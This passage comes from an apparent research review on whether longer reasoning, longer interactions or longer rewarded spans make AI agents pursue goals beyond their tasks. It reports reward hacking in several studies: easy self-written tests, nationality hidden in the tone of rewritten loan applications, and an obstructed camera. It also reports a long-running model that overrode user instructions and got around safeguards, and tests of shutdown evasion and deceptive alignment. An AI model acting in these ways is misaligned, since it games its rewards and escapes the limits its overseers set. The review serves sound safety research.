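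Suppose that thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.9 in the first step, and the program then earns 0.6 against the thorough tests and 1.0 against the easy ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with easy ones, so it favours the easy tests. MONA updates the first step using only that step's reward, which is 0.9 in both cases, so it gives the easy tests no advantage.

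These numbers are invented, but the results had the same pattern. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write easy tests, so it earned high rewards while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, although both methods used the same scores. Each method ran with ten random seeds, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the model began with a prompt telling it to be a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

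Another experiment in the paper shows that updating one step at a time isn't enough to keep the rewarded span short. An agent had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Ordinary training taught the agent to hide nationality in the tone of the text, so that the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this. When the researchers instead based the approval on what happened after a frozen model completed the task, the hidden signals returned. The later decision could again affect the reward for the rewrite, so the rewarded span extended beyond one step even though the update still covered only one.

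The language-model experiments had only two steps. For longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in, so an agent that obstructs the camera can push in two. The second block is worth taking up to 100 extra steps for. The agent became more likely to obstruct the camera as the training updates took more future steps into account. When approval was inaccurate, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task well, so a short horizon can reduce performance.

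This is good evidence that the rewarded span can change behaviour while the task stays the same. It is only indirect evidence about persistent goals, because each of these hacks took place within one episode. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA only removes an incentive. A model that acquired a character or a goal from other training might still carry out a multi-step hack.

Someone who thinks long reasoning is enough to produce persistent goal pursuit could also reply that MONA doesn't change training within a reasoning trace. The method counts everything between two observations or rewards as one step, so the whole invented proof would be a single step, and training would still reward any plan inside it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop hacks within one step, such as a program that recognises the tests and prints stored answers. They advise making steps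 small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

Training on approval could also give a model a long-term goal, even if the rewarded span is short. Carlsmith describes trainers who want a model to increase a company's profit over a year but can't wait a year for each update, so they could instead reward actions that look likely to increase it. The model might then learn to please its assessors, or it might come to pursue the long-term profit itself. MONA's approval works in much the same way. A short rewarded span removes the incentive to exploit later rewards, but the model could still learn a long-term goal from feedback about long-term plans.

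### What the three views predict

The table applies each view to four training set-ups, assuming a single outcome reward at the end. Each rating is a prediction of how strongly a set-up should encourage goals beyond the task, compared with the others. The ratings are inferences from the arguments above, not forecasts by these writers.

| Training set-up | If interaction length matters | If long reasoning is enough | If the rewarded span matters |
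|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning, few turns (a quick factual question) | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Long reasoning, few turns (a competition mathematics problem) | Weak | Strong | Weak, because the consequences end with the answer |
| Short reasoning, many turns (shopping on a website) | Strong | Weak | Stronger, because early actions affect a much later score |
| Long reasoning, many turns (repairing software with careful thought at each turn) | Strong | Strong | Stronger, for the same reason |

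The first two views predict opposite results in the two middle rows. The first and third views predict the same result in every row as long as the trainers use an outcome reward, so comparing agents trained for 10 and 40 turns can't distinguish them. If the trainers keep the 40 turns but reward each one separately, as in MONA, the first view still predicts a strong effect, while the third predicts a weak one. These predictions are reversed for the business plan with a year's delay, which has a long rewarded span but no turns.

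The third column depends on how one measures the span. The mathematics problem has a long span if measured in tokens, and the third view then predicts much the same as the second for that row. It has almost no span if measured by effects outside the text. Carlsmith's definition uses calendar time, but he also doubts that models will think in those terms, so the choice of measure matters for substance as well as wording.

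The three views differ less on task persistence, because proofs and repairs both reward recovery from mistakes. Measurements of agents' behaviour after longer training mostly concern task persistence and goal stability. Tests of instrumental behaviour, meaning the pursuit of things useful for almost any goal, such as resources or continued operation, are more relevant to the third kind of persistence.

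A fair comparison would also have to control for ability, because an agent that can't find a way around a blocked link will look less persistent than one that can, whatever their goals. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same 40-turn tasks, rewarding the first with one final score and the second with separate approval for each turn. They could stop training when both copies finish about the same share of tasks, then give both a chance to keep working toward the outcome after the task is over.

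## What does training on longer interactions change in an agent's behaviour?

An agent that finishes more tasks after multi-turn training may have learned to choose better actions, to recover from bad ones, or just to keep going for longer. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's next actions in the same situations before and after training.

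In the main comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with GRPO and an outcome reward. One task was FrozenLake, a grid on which the agent has up to 70 moves to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The other was a coding task in which the agent has up to ten turns to submit a program, see how it does on a set of tests, and revise it.

### Better recovery without better moves

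It is hard to score a single action, because one that looks poor may pay off later. Zhu and colleagues used these two tasks because each allows a fairly reliable score for every step. They worked as follows:

1. They ran both versions of the model and collected situations from the middle of the runs, half from each version.
2. They gave both versions the same situation, with the same history, and sampled 16 possible next actions from each.
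3. They scored every action and compared the two averages.

In FrozenLake, a program can work out the value of any move exactly by assuming that the agent plays perfectly afterwards. If reaching the goal earns 1, and a move leaves the goal $n$ moves away with enough turns left to get there, the value is

$$Q^* = 0.95^n$$

A move that leaves the goal ten moves away is worth about 0.60, and one that leaves it twelve moves away is worth about 0.54. In the coding task, the score was the share of tests the submitted program passed.

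The trained version had the better average in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of coding situations. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331, while the score for single actions fell by 0.097.

Part of the measured decline may be a reasonable response to a generous turn limit. A program earns the same outcome reward whether it passes on the second turn or the ninth, so training doesn't discourage a rough first draft that the agent can fix later. The draft also produces test results, which the score for single actions doesn't count. In FrozenLake, the factor of 0.95 lowers the score for detours that don't reduce the agent's reward in training. The decline would still matter in a task where one bad action can't be undone.

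The trained version did better right after an error. In FrozenLake, the researchers inserted a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In the coding task, they had a smaller model change the program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained version then chose the better action in 65.7% of FrozenLake situations and 67.3% of coding situations. When both versions continued from the same errors to the end of the task, the success rate rose from 38.6% before training to 51.3% after it in FrozenLake, and from 22.9% to 38.5% in coding.

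The trained version did better after errors but no better in ordinary situations, so a general rise in ability can't easily explain its advantage. It seems to have learned something more specific about what to do after an error.

Zhu and colleagues describe the inserted errors as stand-ins for real ones. An agent's own mistakes may be harder to correct, because the misunderstanding that caused them often remains. A smaller test used 191 faulty tool calls that the two versions had made themselves. The trained version corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, and the original version corrected 27.2%.

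The trained version's advantage also appeared late in an episode. In early turns it did no better than the original, or slightly worse. This may largely be the same finding, because an agent in the coding task reaches its eighth turn only if its first seven programs failed, so late turns mostly call for recovery.

Whole tasks can improve in this way even if single actions don't, because a repaired error no longer ruins the attempt. Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation based on probabilities. On a set of command-line tasks, the original model gave the trained model's individual actions roughly the same probability as its own, but the trained model's complete successful runs were far more likely under the trained model than under the original. Small changes can compound like this. If training makes each of 40 turns 1.2 times as likely, it makes the whole run about 1,470 times as likely.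 But the gap in probability for whole runs is weak evidence about why training helps, because almost any model gives its own output a higher probability than another model does.

The pattern also depends on how the trainers assign credit. Training with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts, improved the model's moves in FrozenLake both in ordinary situations and after errors. In coding, where two attempts rarely pass through the same state, GiGPO did not consistently improve single actions. Training on many turns with one final score can therefore produce an agent that is better at repairing mistakes than at avoiding them, but the number of turns alone doesn't determine this.

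### What the turn limit teaches

If an agent has learned to rely on recovery, it should do worse when it has little time to recover. Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing the turn limit after training. The table gives the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts. The last column is for a model trained with varying turn limits.

| Task and full limit | Limit in the test | Before training | Trained at the full limit | Trained at mixed limits |
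|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | a quarter | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| | full | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Coding, 10 turns | a quarter | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| | full | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| Tool calls, 24 turns | a quarter | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| | full | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Database queries, 10 turns | a quarter | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| | full | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

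Training helped on every task at the full limit, but at a quarter of the limit it helped on none and did some harm on three. The harm was larger for the 8B model on the coding task, where success at a quarter of the limit fell from 42.8% to 31.5% after training. The coding tasks were still possible under the short limit, since an agent can in principle submit a correct program on its first turn.

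Zhu and colleagues trained an agent with mixed turn limits, keeping the reward the same. For each group of attempts, they drew a limit at random, from a tenth of the full limit to all of it, and told the agent how many turns it had. The resulting agent did better under tight limits and at least as well under the full one, and the quality of its single actions no longer fell during training. Its limit averaged only about 55% of the full one, so it learned to use long episodes without having the full length in every attempt. The habit of leaving problems for later seems to come from always having plenty of turns.

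A tight limit on turns can also keep an agent from learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Kalyan and Andrews (2025) trained Qwen3-14B to answer legal questions by searching Singapore court judgments. Without a tight limit, the share of attempts that cited the right document rose from about 40% to 85% over 300 training steps. With a limit of two turns, the share stayed at around 10–15%.

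Kalyan and Andrews blame a shortage of successful attempts, which GRPO needs for comparison, but that is probably not the whole explanation. If 12.5% of attempts cite the right document, about 55% of groups of six will contain at least one that does, and the reward also gave partial credit for finding the document. Two turns may also have left little to learn. The agent could make only one tool call per turn, so it had to answer after two searches, or after one search and one look at a document.

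After training, the unrestricted agent searched for longer, averaging 6.2 turns instead of 3.7, and its accuracy rose from 53% to 85%. The reward mildly favoured shorter searches, because a correct answer scored higher if the agent reached it in fewer turns. Saying "I don't know" also scored higher than a wrong answer, so the agent could stop without an answer and do better than if it had guessed wrong. The extra turns were evidently useful enough to outweigh the bonus for speed. When Kalyan and Andrews varied the turn limit at test time, the original model stopped improving after six turns, while the trained one was still improving at ten.

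The agent kept searching when its first results weren't enough, which is decent evidence of task persistence. But better search queries could explain part of the gain in accuracy.

Giving an agent many turns too early in training can teach it less useful habits. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents that work with both text and images. In training by distillation, where a model learns to match a teacher, a fixed limit of 75 turns gave early results close to those of a 25-turn run, but performance then declined. The paper observes more generally that, under a large fixed limit, early attempts often contain many poor actions after the agent has lost the right direction, so these actions make up much of its practice.

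### Longer episodes with the same rewarded span

Lengthening an episode usually lengthens the rewarded span too. In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) lengthened the episode but kept the rewarded span fixed. They trained a model to write notes for a second model, the player, which plays repeated games of poker or rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a hidden strategy. The player never changes and remembers nothing between games. After each game, the note-writer reads what happened, revises its theory of the opponent and gives the player advice for the next game.

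Cai and colleagues trained one note-writing model on two-turn episodes and another on five-turn episodes, where a turn is a whole game and the note that follows it. They then tested both models over ten games. The player did consistently better with notes from the model trained on five-turn episodes. The gap appeared after the first few games and then widened, though the paper gives this comparison only as curves.

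In both cases, the reward for each note was the result of the next game alone. Longer episodes therefore changed the note-writer's behaviour without rewarding it for the results of later games, probably because they gave it different situations to practise on. In a two-game episode, the model writes one useful note from scratch, whereas in a five-game episode it writes four, three of which revise an earlier note in light of new evidence. Training only on two-game episodes gives the model little chance to learn to correct its own notes.

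Cai and colleagues also tried rewarding each note by the results of all the later games in the episode. The player won an average of only 0.61 chips per poker game, compared with 2.03 when only the next game counted, and training often collapsed. They attribute this to luck in later games, which is unrelated to the note.

The number of turns therefore mattered for learning to keep track of an opponent, even though the rewarded span was one game. That counts against the view that only the rewarded span matters, at least for skills. It is not evidence about goals, because the game set the aim of winning and that aim never changed. The agent carried beliefs from one game to the next, and could keep them too long. When the opponent's strategy changed every two games, the average poker result fell from 2.03 to 1.21 chips because notes that had been right became out of date.

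### Stopping too soon and carrying on too long

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) gives the most detailed account of agents persisting too little or too much. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had produced about 59,000 sessions of work in a command-line terminal, and Qwen3-8B learned to reproduce its actions. This was imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so Qwen3-8B made no attempts of its own during training and received no reward.

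Dang and colleagues trained four copies of the student on the same sessions, cut off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. The tokens are spread over many turns, so a higher cutoff trains the student on later parts of each session, including what the teacher did after its first attempts failed. The cutoff doesn't measure reasoning length, because raising it need not make any single reasoning trace longer.

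Each copy then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. In the table, a recovery is a successful attempt in which at least one command produced an error.

| Tokens of each session | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Recoveries | Repairing a Fortran build | Web scraper | Editing in vim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 61 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
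| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 72 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 82 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 83 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Dang and colleagues describe the 4,000-token agent as stopping too early, the 12,000-token agent as recovering productively and the 16,000-token agent as persisting too much.

There is fairly good evidence that the 4,000-token agent stops too early. On the web-scraper task, it never recovered after seeing the bug. It either dismissed the faulty output as acceptable or edited the final report instead of the corrupted data behind it. This may be because it saw the endings only of training sessions that finished within 4,000 tokens, so it had no examples of a teacher struggling for a long time and then succeeding.

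Training on longer sessions also seems to have taught the agent to recover from failures. The Fortran build always fails at first, so the agent has to recover to succeed, and the 16,000-token agent did so in seven of eight attempts. It used 12.9 turns per attempt, fewer than the 8,000-token agent's 15.5, so it wasn't succeeding just by trying more things.

Across all tasks, however, recoveries made up 78% of successes at 4,000 tokens and 75% at 16,000. Recoveries and error-free successes both became more common, which suggests that the longer sessions improved the agent generally. The count is crude because the program that made it looked only for error messages in the terminal. When Dang and colleagues sorted the successes on 36 tasks by hand, the share of recoveries rose slightly, from 39% to 44%.

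The evidence that longer training makes agents too persistent is weaker. It rests partly on a text-editing task in vim, where the 16,000-token agent succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts and took 23.1 turns per attempt, while the 8,000-token agent succeeded in 5 of 8 and took 13.0. But if two agents each had a 50% chance of success and made eight attempts, their totals would differ by at least two about 45% of the time, and Dang and colleagues treat gaps of one or two as noise. The 4,000-token agent took even more turns, 28.3, and the 12,000-token agent did worst. This pattern would be unexpected if longer training steadily made agents more reluctant to stop.

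Average run length is also hard to interpret. Successful attempts averaged 10.8 turns at 12,000 tokens and 12.7 at 16,000. The share of them that finished within 20 turns was 89% at 8,000 tokens and 81% at 16,000. Part of this drop arises because the 16,000-token agent could solve tasks that need long runs. It cracked one password-protected archive in five of eight attempts, at about 33 turns each, while the 8,000-token agent never cracked it.

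The failed attempts on the web scraper are more convincing. There, the 16,000-token agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and kept making corrections, sometimes breaking the script. In other attempts, it made a superficial check and stopped while real faults remained. The agent seems to judge badly whether the work is finished, which can make it stop too late or too soon. A simple drive to continue wouldn't explain the early stops.

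When Dang and colleagues trained an agent first with a cutoff of 8,000 tokens and then on all the eligible sessions up to 16,000, it succeeded 123 times, compared with the plateau of 110. The plateau therefore doesn't show that 16,000 tokens is inherently too long. The order of training may not be the only cause of the improvement, because this schedule also involved further passes over the long sessions.

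An agent that keeps polishing a finished script is persisting at its task with poor judgement about when to stop. This can look like pursuing a goal beyond the task, but the agent is still working on the script the user asked for, and nobody has told it that the work is done.

None of these studies tested whether an agent keeps pursuing an outcome after its task is over. Zhu and colleagues, Kalyan and Andrews, Cai and colleagues, and Dang and colleagues all trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on assigned tasks and scored them only on those tasks. Their results make it likely that practice with more turns improves recovery from setbacks, if the agent has enough turns left to recover. An agent could get much better at recovering and still stop as soon as the user told it to.

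## What do tests of goal pursuit show for each kind of length?

The studies of multi-turn training didn't test for instrumental behaviour, such as seeking resources or avoiding shutdown. One study tracked such behaviour through training, but in a reasoning model that only answered questions about imagined situations.

### Instrumental answers during training on reasoning

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The developers trained it first to imitate example responses, then on preferences between responses, and finally with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, which DeepSeek also used for R1-Zero. The study tested 16 copies: one taken after imitation training, one after preference training, 13 during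 reinforcement learning, and the finished model.

The test was InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts that He, Li and colleagues first used in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) to ask whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The title refers to an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which takes over everything it can to make more. The prompts cover six behaviours: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deceiving people. In one prompt, the model is organising a climate conference, learns that influential sceptics plan to attend, and has to describe what it would do, including any steps that people might not notice.

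Each response could be at most 1,024 tokens. GPT-4o scored each one from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour in question, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

| Point in training | Instrumental answers | Prompts, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 19 |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% | 29 |
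| Step 175 | 34.2% | 26 |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 35 |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 29 |
| Step 450 | 35.5% | 27 |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 17 |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% | 13 |
| Finished model | 11.8% | 9 |

Reinforcement learning seems to have hardly changed the rate for about 450 steps and then lowered it. Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a decline, but most of the rise came from preference training, before reinforcement learning began. Over the nine copies from step 50 to step 450, the rate averaged 38.0%, almost exactly the same as after preference training. The peak at step 200 may be noise, since it is only six prompts above that level and the copies just before and after it are much lower.

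The decline is less likely to be noise. Between the imitation stage and the finished model, 16 prompts changed category, and 13 went from instrumental to not instrumental. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The paper's own tests also support a decline, although the abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 and the text gives 0.009 and 0.02 for what appear to be the same two tests. In a 32B model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

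A bigger problem is that the decline depends on one judge, GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same 7B responses and agreed with GPT-4o in 69% of cases on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate agreement. However, the average gap between the two judges' scores equalled GPT-4o's own average score, at 0.224 for the finished model and 0.303 for the copy from after the imitation stage. This suggests that Gemini gave almost every response a score near zero. Agreement would then rise to 88% for the finished model simply because GPT-4o found fewer instrumental answers. If so, Gemini either found hardly any instrumental behaviour at any stage or failed to score the responses properly, and its scores don't independently confirm the decline.

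The 1,024-token limit could also have caused part of the decline. Reasoning models often write far more than that before they answer. If the later copies wrote longer traces, the limit would have cut off more responses before they reached a plan, leaving the judge with less to mark as instrumental.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown, but they allow that training may have made answers expressing these goals less likely without changing anything deeper in the model. Either way, the result is weak evidence against the claim in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* that reinforcement learning on hard problems will bring out strategic behaviour. It doesn't show how the model would act, because a model can describe a plan to avoid shutdown without being disposed to carry it out, or be disposed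 to avoid shutdown without describing a plan. The study also didn't vary reasoning length separately from the amount of training.

### Longer attempts and less consistent errors

A model that persistently pursued a wrong goal would probably go wrong in similar ways on every attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how much models' errors vary across many attempts at the same task. They measured reasoning length in tokens on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and interaction length in actions on SWE-bench, where agents repair real software.

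The study splits a model's error into two parts. Bias is the error that remains in the model's average result, and variance measures how much the individual attempts differ from that average. On SWE-bench, an agent makes $R = 30$ attempts at a task that has $T$ tests, and $y_{r,j}$ is 1 if attempt $r$ passes test $j$ and 0 if it fails. With $\bar{y}_j$ as the share of attempts that pass test $j$, the split is

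$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(1-y_{r,j})^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(1-\bar{y}_j)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(y_{r,j}-\bar{y}_j)^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance across all tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 when an agent fails the same tests every time, and it approaches 1 when nearly all the error comes from variation between attempts. The table shows it for three invented agents on a task with two tests.

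| How often the agent passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test always, second test never | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Each test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Each test 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first two agents have the same average score but fail differently. The agent that passes each test 90% of the time makes a fifth as many errors as the others but has the highest error-incoherence. This is because error-incoherence is a share of the errors and doesn't depend on how many there are.

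Hägele and colleagues used a similar split for GPQA, based on the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, and sorted the tasks by how many tokens or actions each model used on average. On both benchmarks, error-incoherence was higher for the tasks with longer attempts.

The same trend appeared on questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would object to being disconnected. In one example, which the researchers chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt. Its answers don't appear to express a settled wish to keep running.

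The models were less accurate on the questions they thought about longest, so those questions may have been harder. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, splitting them at that task's median length. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence on both benchmarks, which task difficulty can't explain, while average scores differed little.

Length still need not be the cause. An agent that misreads a file early on may need more actions and also end up with an unusual repair, so the misreading would explain both. Experiments that change the length directly are better evidence, but their results for reasoning are mixed. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, GPQA accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They think a larger budget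 may help models go back and correct mistakes. By contrast, Ghosal and colleagues found that forcing models to think for longer made their outputs more varied. The effect seems to depend more on how a model uses the extra tokens than on how many it uses.

There was no similar experiment with the number of actions on SWE-bench. The closest was an artificial task in which small networks learned to copy an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each predicted step determined the starting point for the next, so small mistakes could build up. Error-incoherence rose as the run went on, although the task stayed the same. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. However, these networks had only imitated correct steps, and Zhu and colleagues found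 that training on many turns can teach an agent to recover from errors.

The SWE-bench results also don't show which kind of length matters. Hägele and colleagues plotted the same runs against the number of actions, total tokens and reasoning tokens, and found similar trends, as one would expect if long runs tend to contain more of all three.

### Objections to the consistency measure

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the results of comparing attempts at the same question. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could justify more. The extra variation would then come from the questions and not from the models. This objection is reasonable for GPQA, where the model has to pick from a fixed list. It is less clear that it applies to SWE-bench, although a longer run can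 presumably reach a wider range of repairs too.

Others object to the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the paper and its publicity confuse the technical definition with the ordinary meaning. If an agent deliberately sabotaged one repair in twenty, at random, and the other nineteen passed, its error-incoherence on a single test would be 95%, although every failure served the same purpose. Conversely, a model that doesn't know a fact may give the same wrong answer every time and count as perfectly coherent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

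One critic asked why it should be reassuring if a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 had an error-incoherence of at least 99.9%. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that this would be a much better position to be in. He is probably right, but it would be better because the bias is tiny, and you can't tell that from error-incoherence, which is only a ratio. A model with a hundred times as much of both kinds of error would have the same ratio.

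Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that on tasks with a known right answer, errors tend to be less predictable in longer attempts. They didn't think their tasks rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful degree, and they worry that bias could dominate when training does reward the wrong thing. Their measure also covers only errors on the task itself, so an agent's goals beyond the task would be hard to detect with it.

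### Keeping an assigned goal over a long run

Goal stability is easier to test because researchers can assign the goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents manage a fictional investment fund, buying and selling shares once per simulated quarter. In some runs, they instructed the agent to keep the companies' carbon emissions low, while emails and news articles pushed it towards profit. In others, they swapped the two goals. The messages never directly ordered the agent to change its goal.

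The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. Over 30 quarters, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift, which suggests that some of the drift came from agents trying to balance two aims that both seemed legitimate.

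In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step and later return to low emissions. Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. The agents failed to sell old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

Arike and colleagues tested whether the amount of text caused the drift. They replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the phase as a series of turns but replaced the agent's messages and tool calls with random strings. This time, drift increased with the number of turns. Text length alone therefore caused little drift, but a long record of the agent's own behaviour seemed to make it more likely to continue the pattern.

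This is the closest any of these studies comes to separating the two lengths, but the evidence is only suggestive. Most of the correlations between this test and the original drift weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings also can't trade, which counts as drift whatever its goal is. Repeated tokens also differ from a reasoning trace, which may remind the agent of its goal or lead it to adopt a different one.

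Later models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it with agents built on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When told to maximise profit but pressured to cut emissions, the agents showed almost no drift over 30 quarters.

The researchers then gave each of the newer agents the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had it continue that run for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini generally kept drifting. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

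The length of the earlier record also seemed to matter. In the version with a temporary goal, GPT-4o mini completed the temporary phase and ten more quarters before a newer agent took over. GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini consistently recovered after a temporary phase of 16 quarters, but only GPT-5.1 did after 32. Most of the others correctly identified the goal and bought the right new shares, but kept the old ones.

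Some of this behavior may reflect confusion about the instructions rather than a lost goal. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. Without that statement, it may have misunderstood what it was allowed to sell.

The same tendency to continue a pattern can make an agent keep a goal it should drop. Menon and colleagues had each agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed its main instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude consistently kept pursuing profit. An observer who didn't know about the new instructions would mistake this for excellent goal stability. The thinking version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched to the new goal.

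Thinking before acting helped in some of these tests, but not reliably. It helped Claude adopt the new goal and helped Gemini recover after 16 quarters, but both versions of Claude drifted when they had to return from a temporary goal. These comparisons also test only thinking while the agent runs. Neither study trained otherwise similar models for different lengths, so the improvement in newer models could come from many changes in their training.

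Results were different in a simulated emergency room, where an agent was instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but faced pressure to put the sickest first. Almost every model recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than trading shares, though Menon and colleagues also suggest the shorter runs and the models' own values. Low drift isn't always desirable, since many people would prefer the agent to drift from its instructions and favour the sickest patients. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which hold firmly to a goal may be harder to correct.

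### A long-running model in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes acted against its users' instructions and got around restrictions. Earlier models usually stopped at such a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it followed the instructions that came with a task even though they conflicted with the user's.

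OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to build new tests. It also added monitoring of whole runs, because steps that seem acceptable one at a time can add up to something a user would never have approved. It restored limited access after testing the changes. OpenAI reports that it has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since then.

OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which fits the research on goal drift. Training them to remember instructions helped the model stay aligned for longer. But forgetting can't explain every incident, since in at least one the model wrote openly that it was getting around a safeguard.

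In these cases, the model overrode limits set by users or developers to keep working on a task. The clearest cases happened while it was doing something a person had asked for, so they are poor examples of a goal that outlasts the task, but they do show that an agent can cause trouble without one.

The incidents also can't show which kind of length was responsible, because the model could both reason at length and take many actions. It could also solve problems that earlier models couldn't, and its training may have differed from theirs in other ways.

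Longer runs also provide more opportunities for something to go wrong, as OpenAI notes. If each action had a 0.1% chance of breaking an instruction, independently of the others, a run of 40 actions would have a 4% chance of containing at least one violation, and a run of 2,000 actions would have an 86% chance, with no change in the agent's goals. Extra opportunities can't be the whole explanation here, because this model also responded differently from earlier ones when it met a restriction. That difference could have come from longer reasoning, more practice at acting or greater ability. To separate these causes, researchers would need to vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the number of actions fixed, and vary the number of actions while keeping the amount of reasoning fixed. They would also need to count the runs in which nothing went wrong as well as the incidents.

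## Did reasoning models become agents by reasoning longer?

OpenAI's long-running model could both reason at length and take many actions, as most leading models now can. A popular explanation is that training models to think for longer made them able to carry out long tasks. An ideal test would compare a model trained to reason but not to act with one trained to act but not to reason at length. Two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, come fairly close to these descriptions.

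### Long reasoning without tools

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, the base model behind its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3. R1's training had four stages:

1. The model imitated thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. It practised reasoning problems by reinforcement learning, much as R1-Zero had.
3. It imitated a further set of examples, which also covered writing and code engineering.
4. It went through another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, with general instructions and preference rewards only in the last 400.

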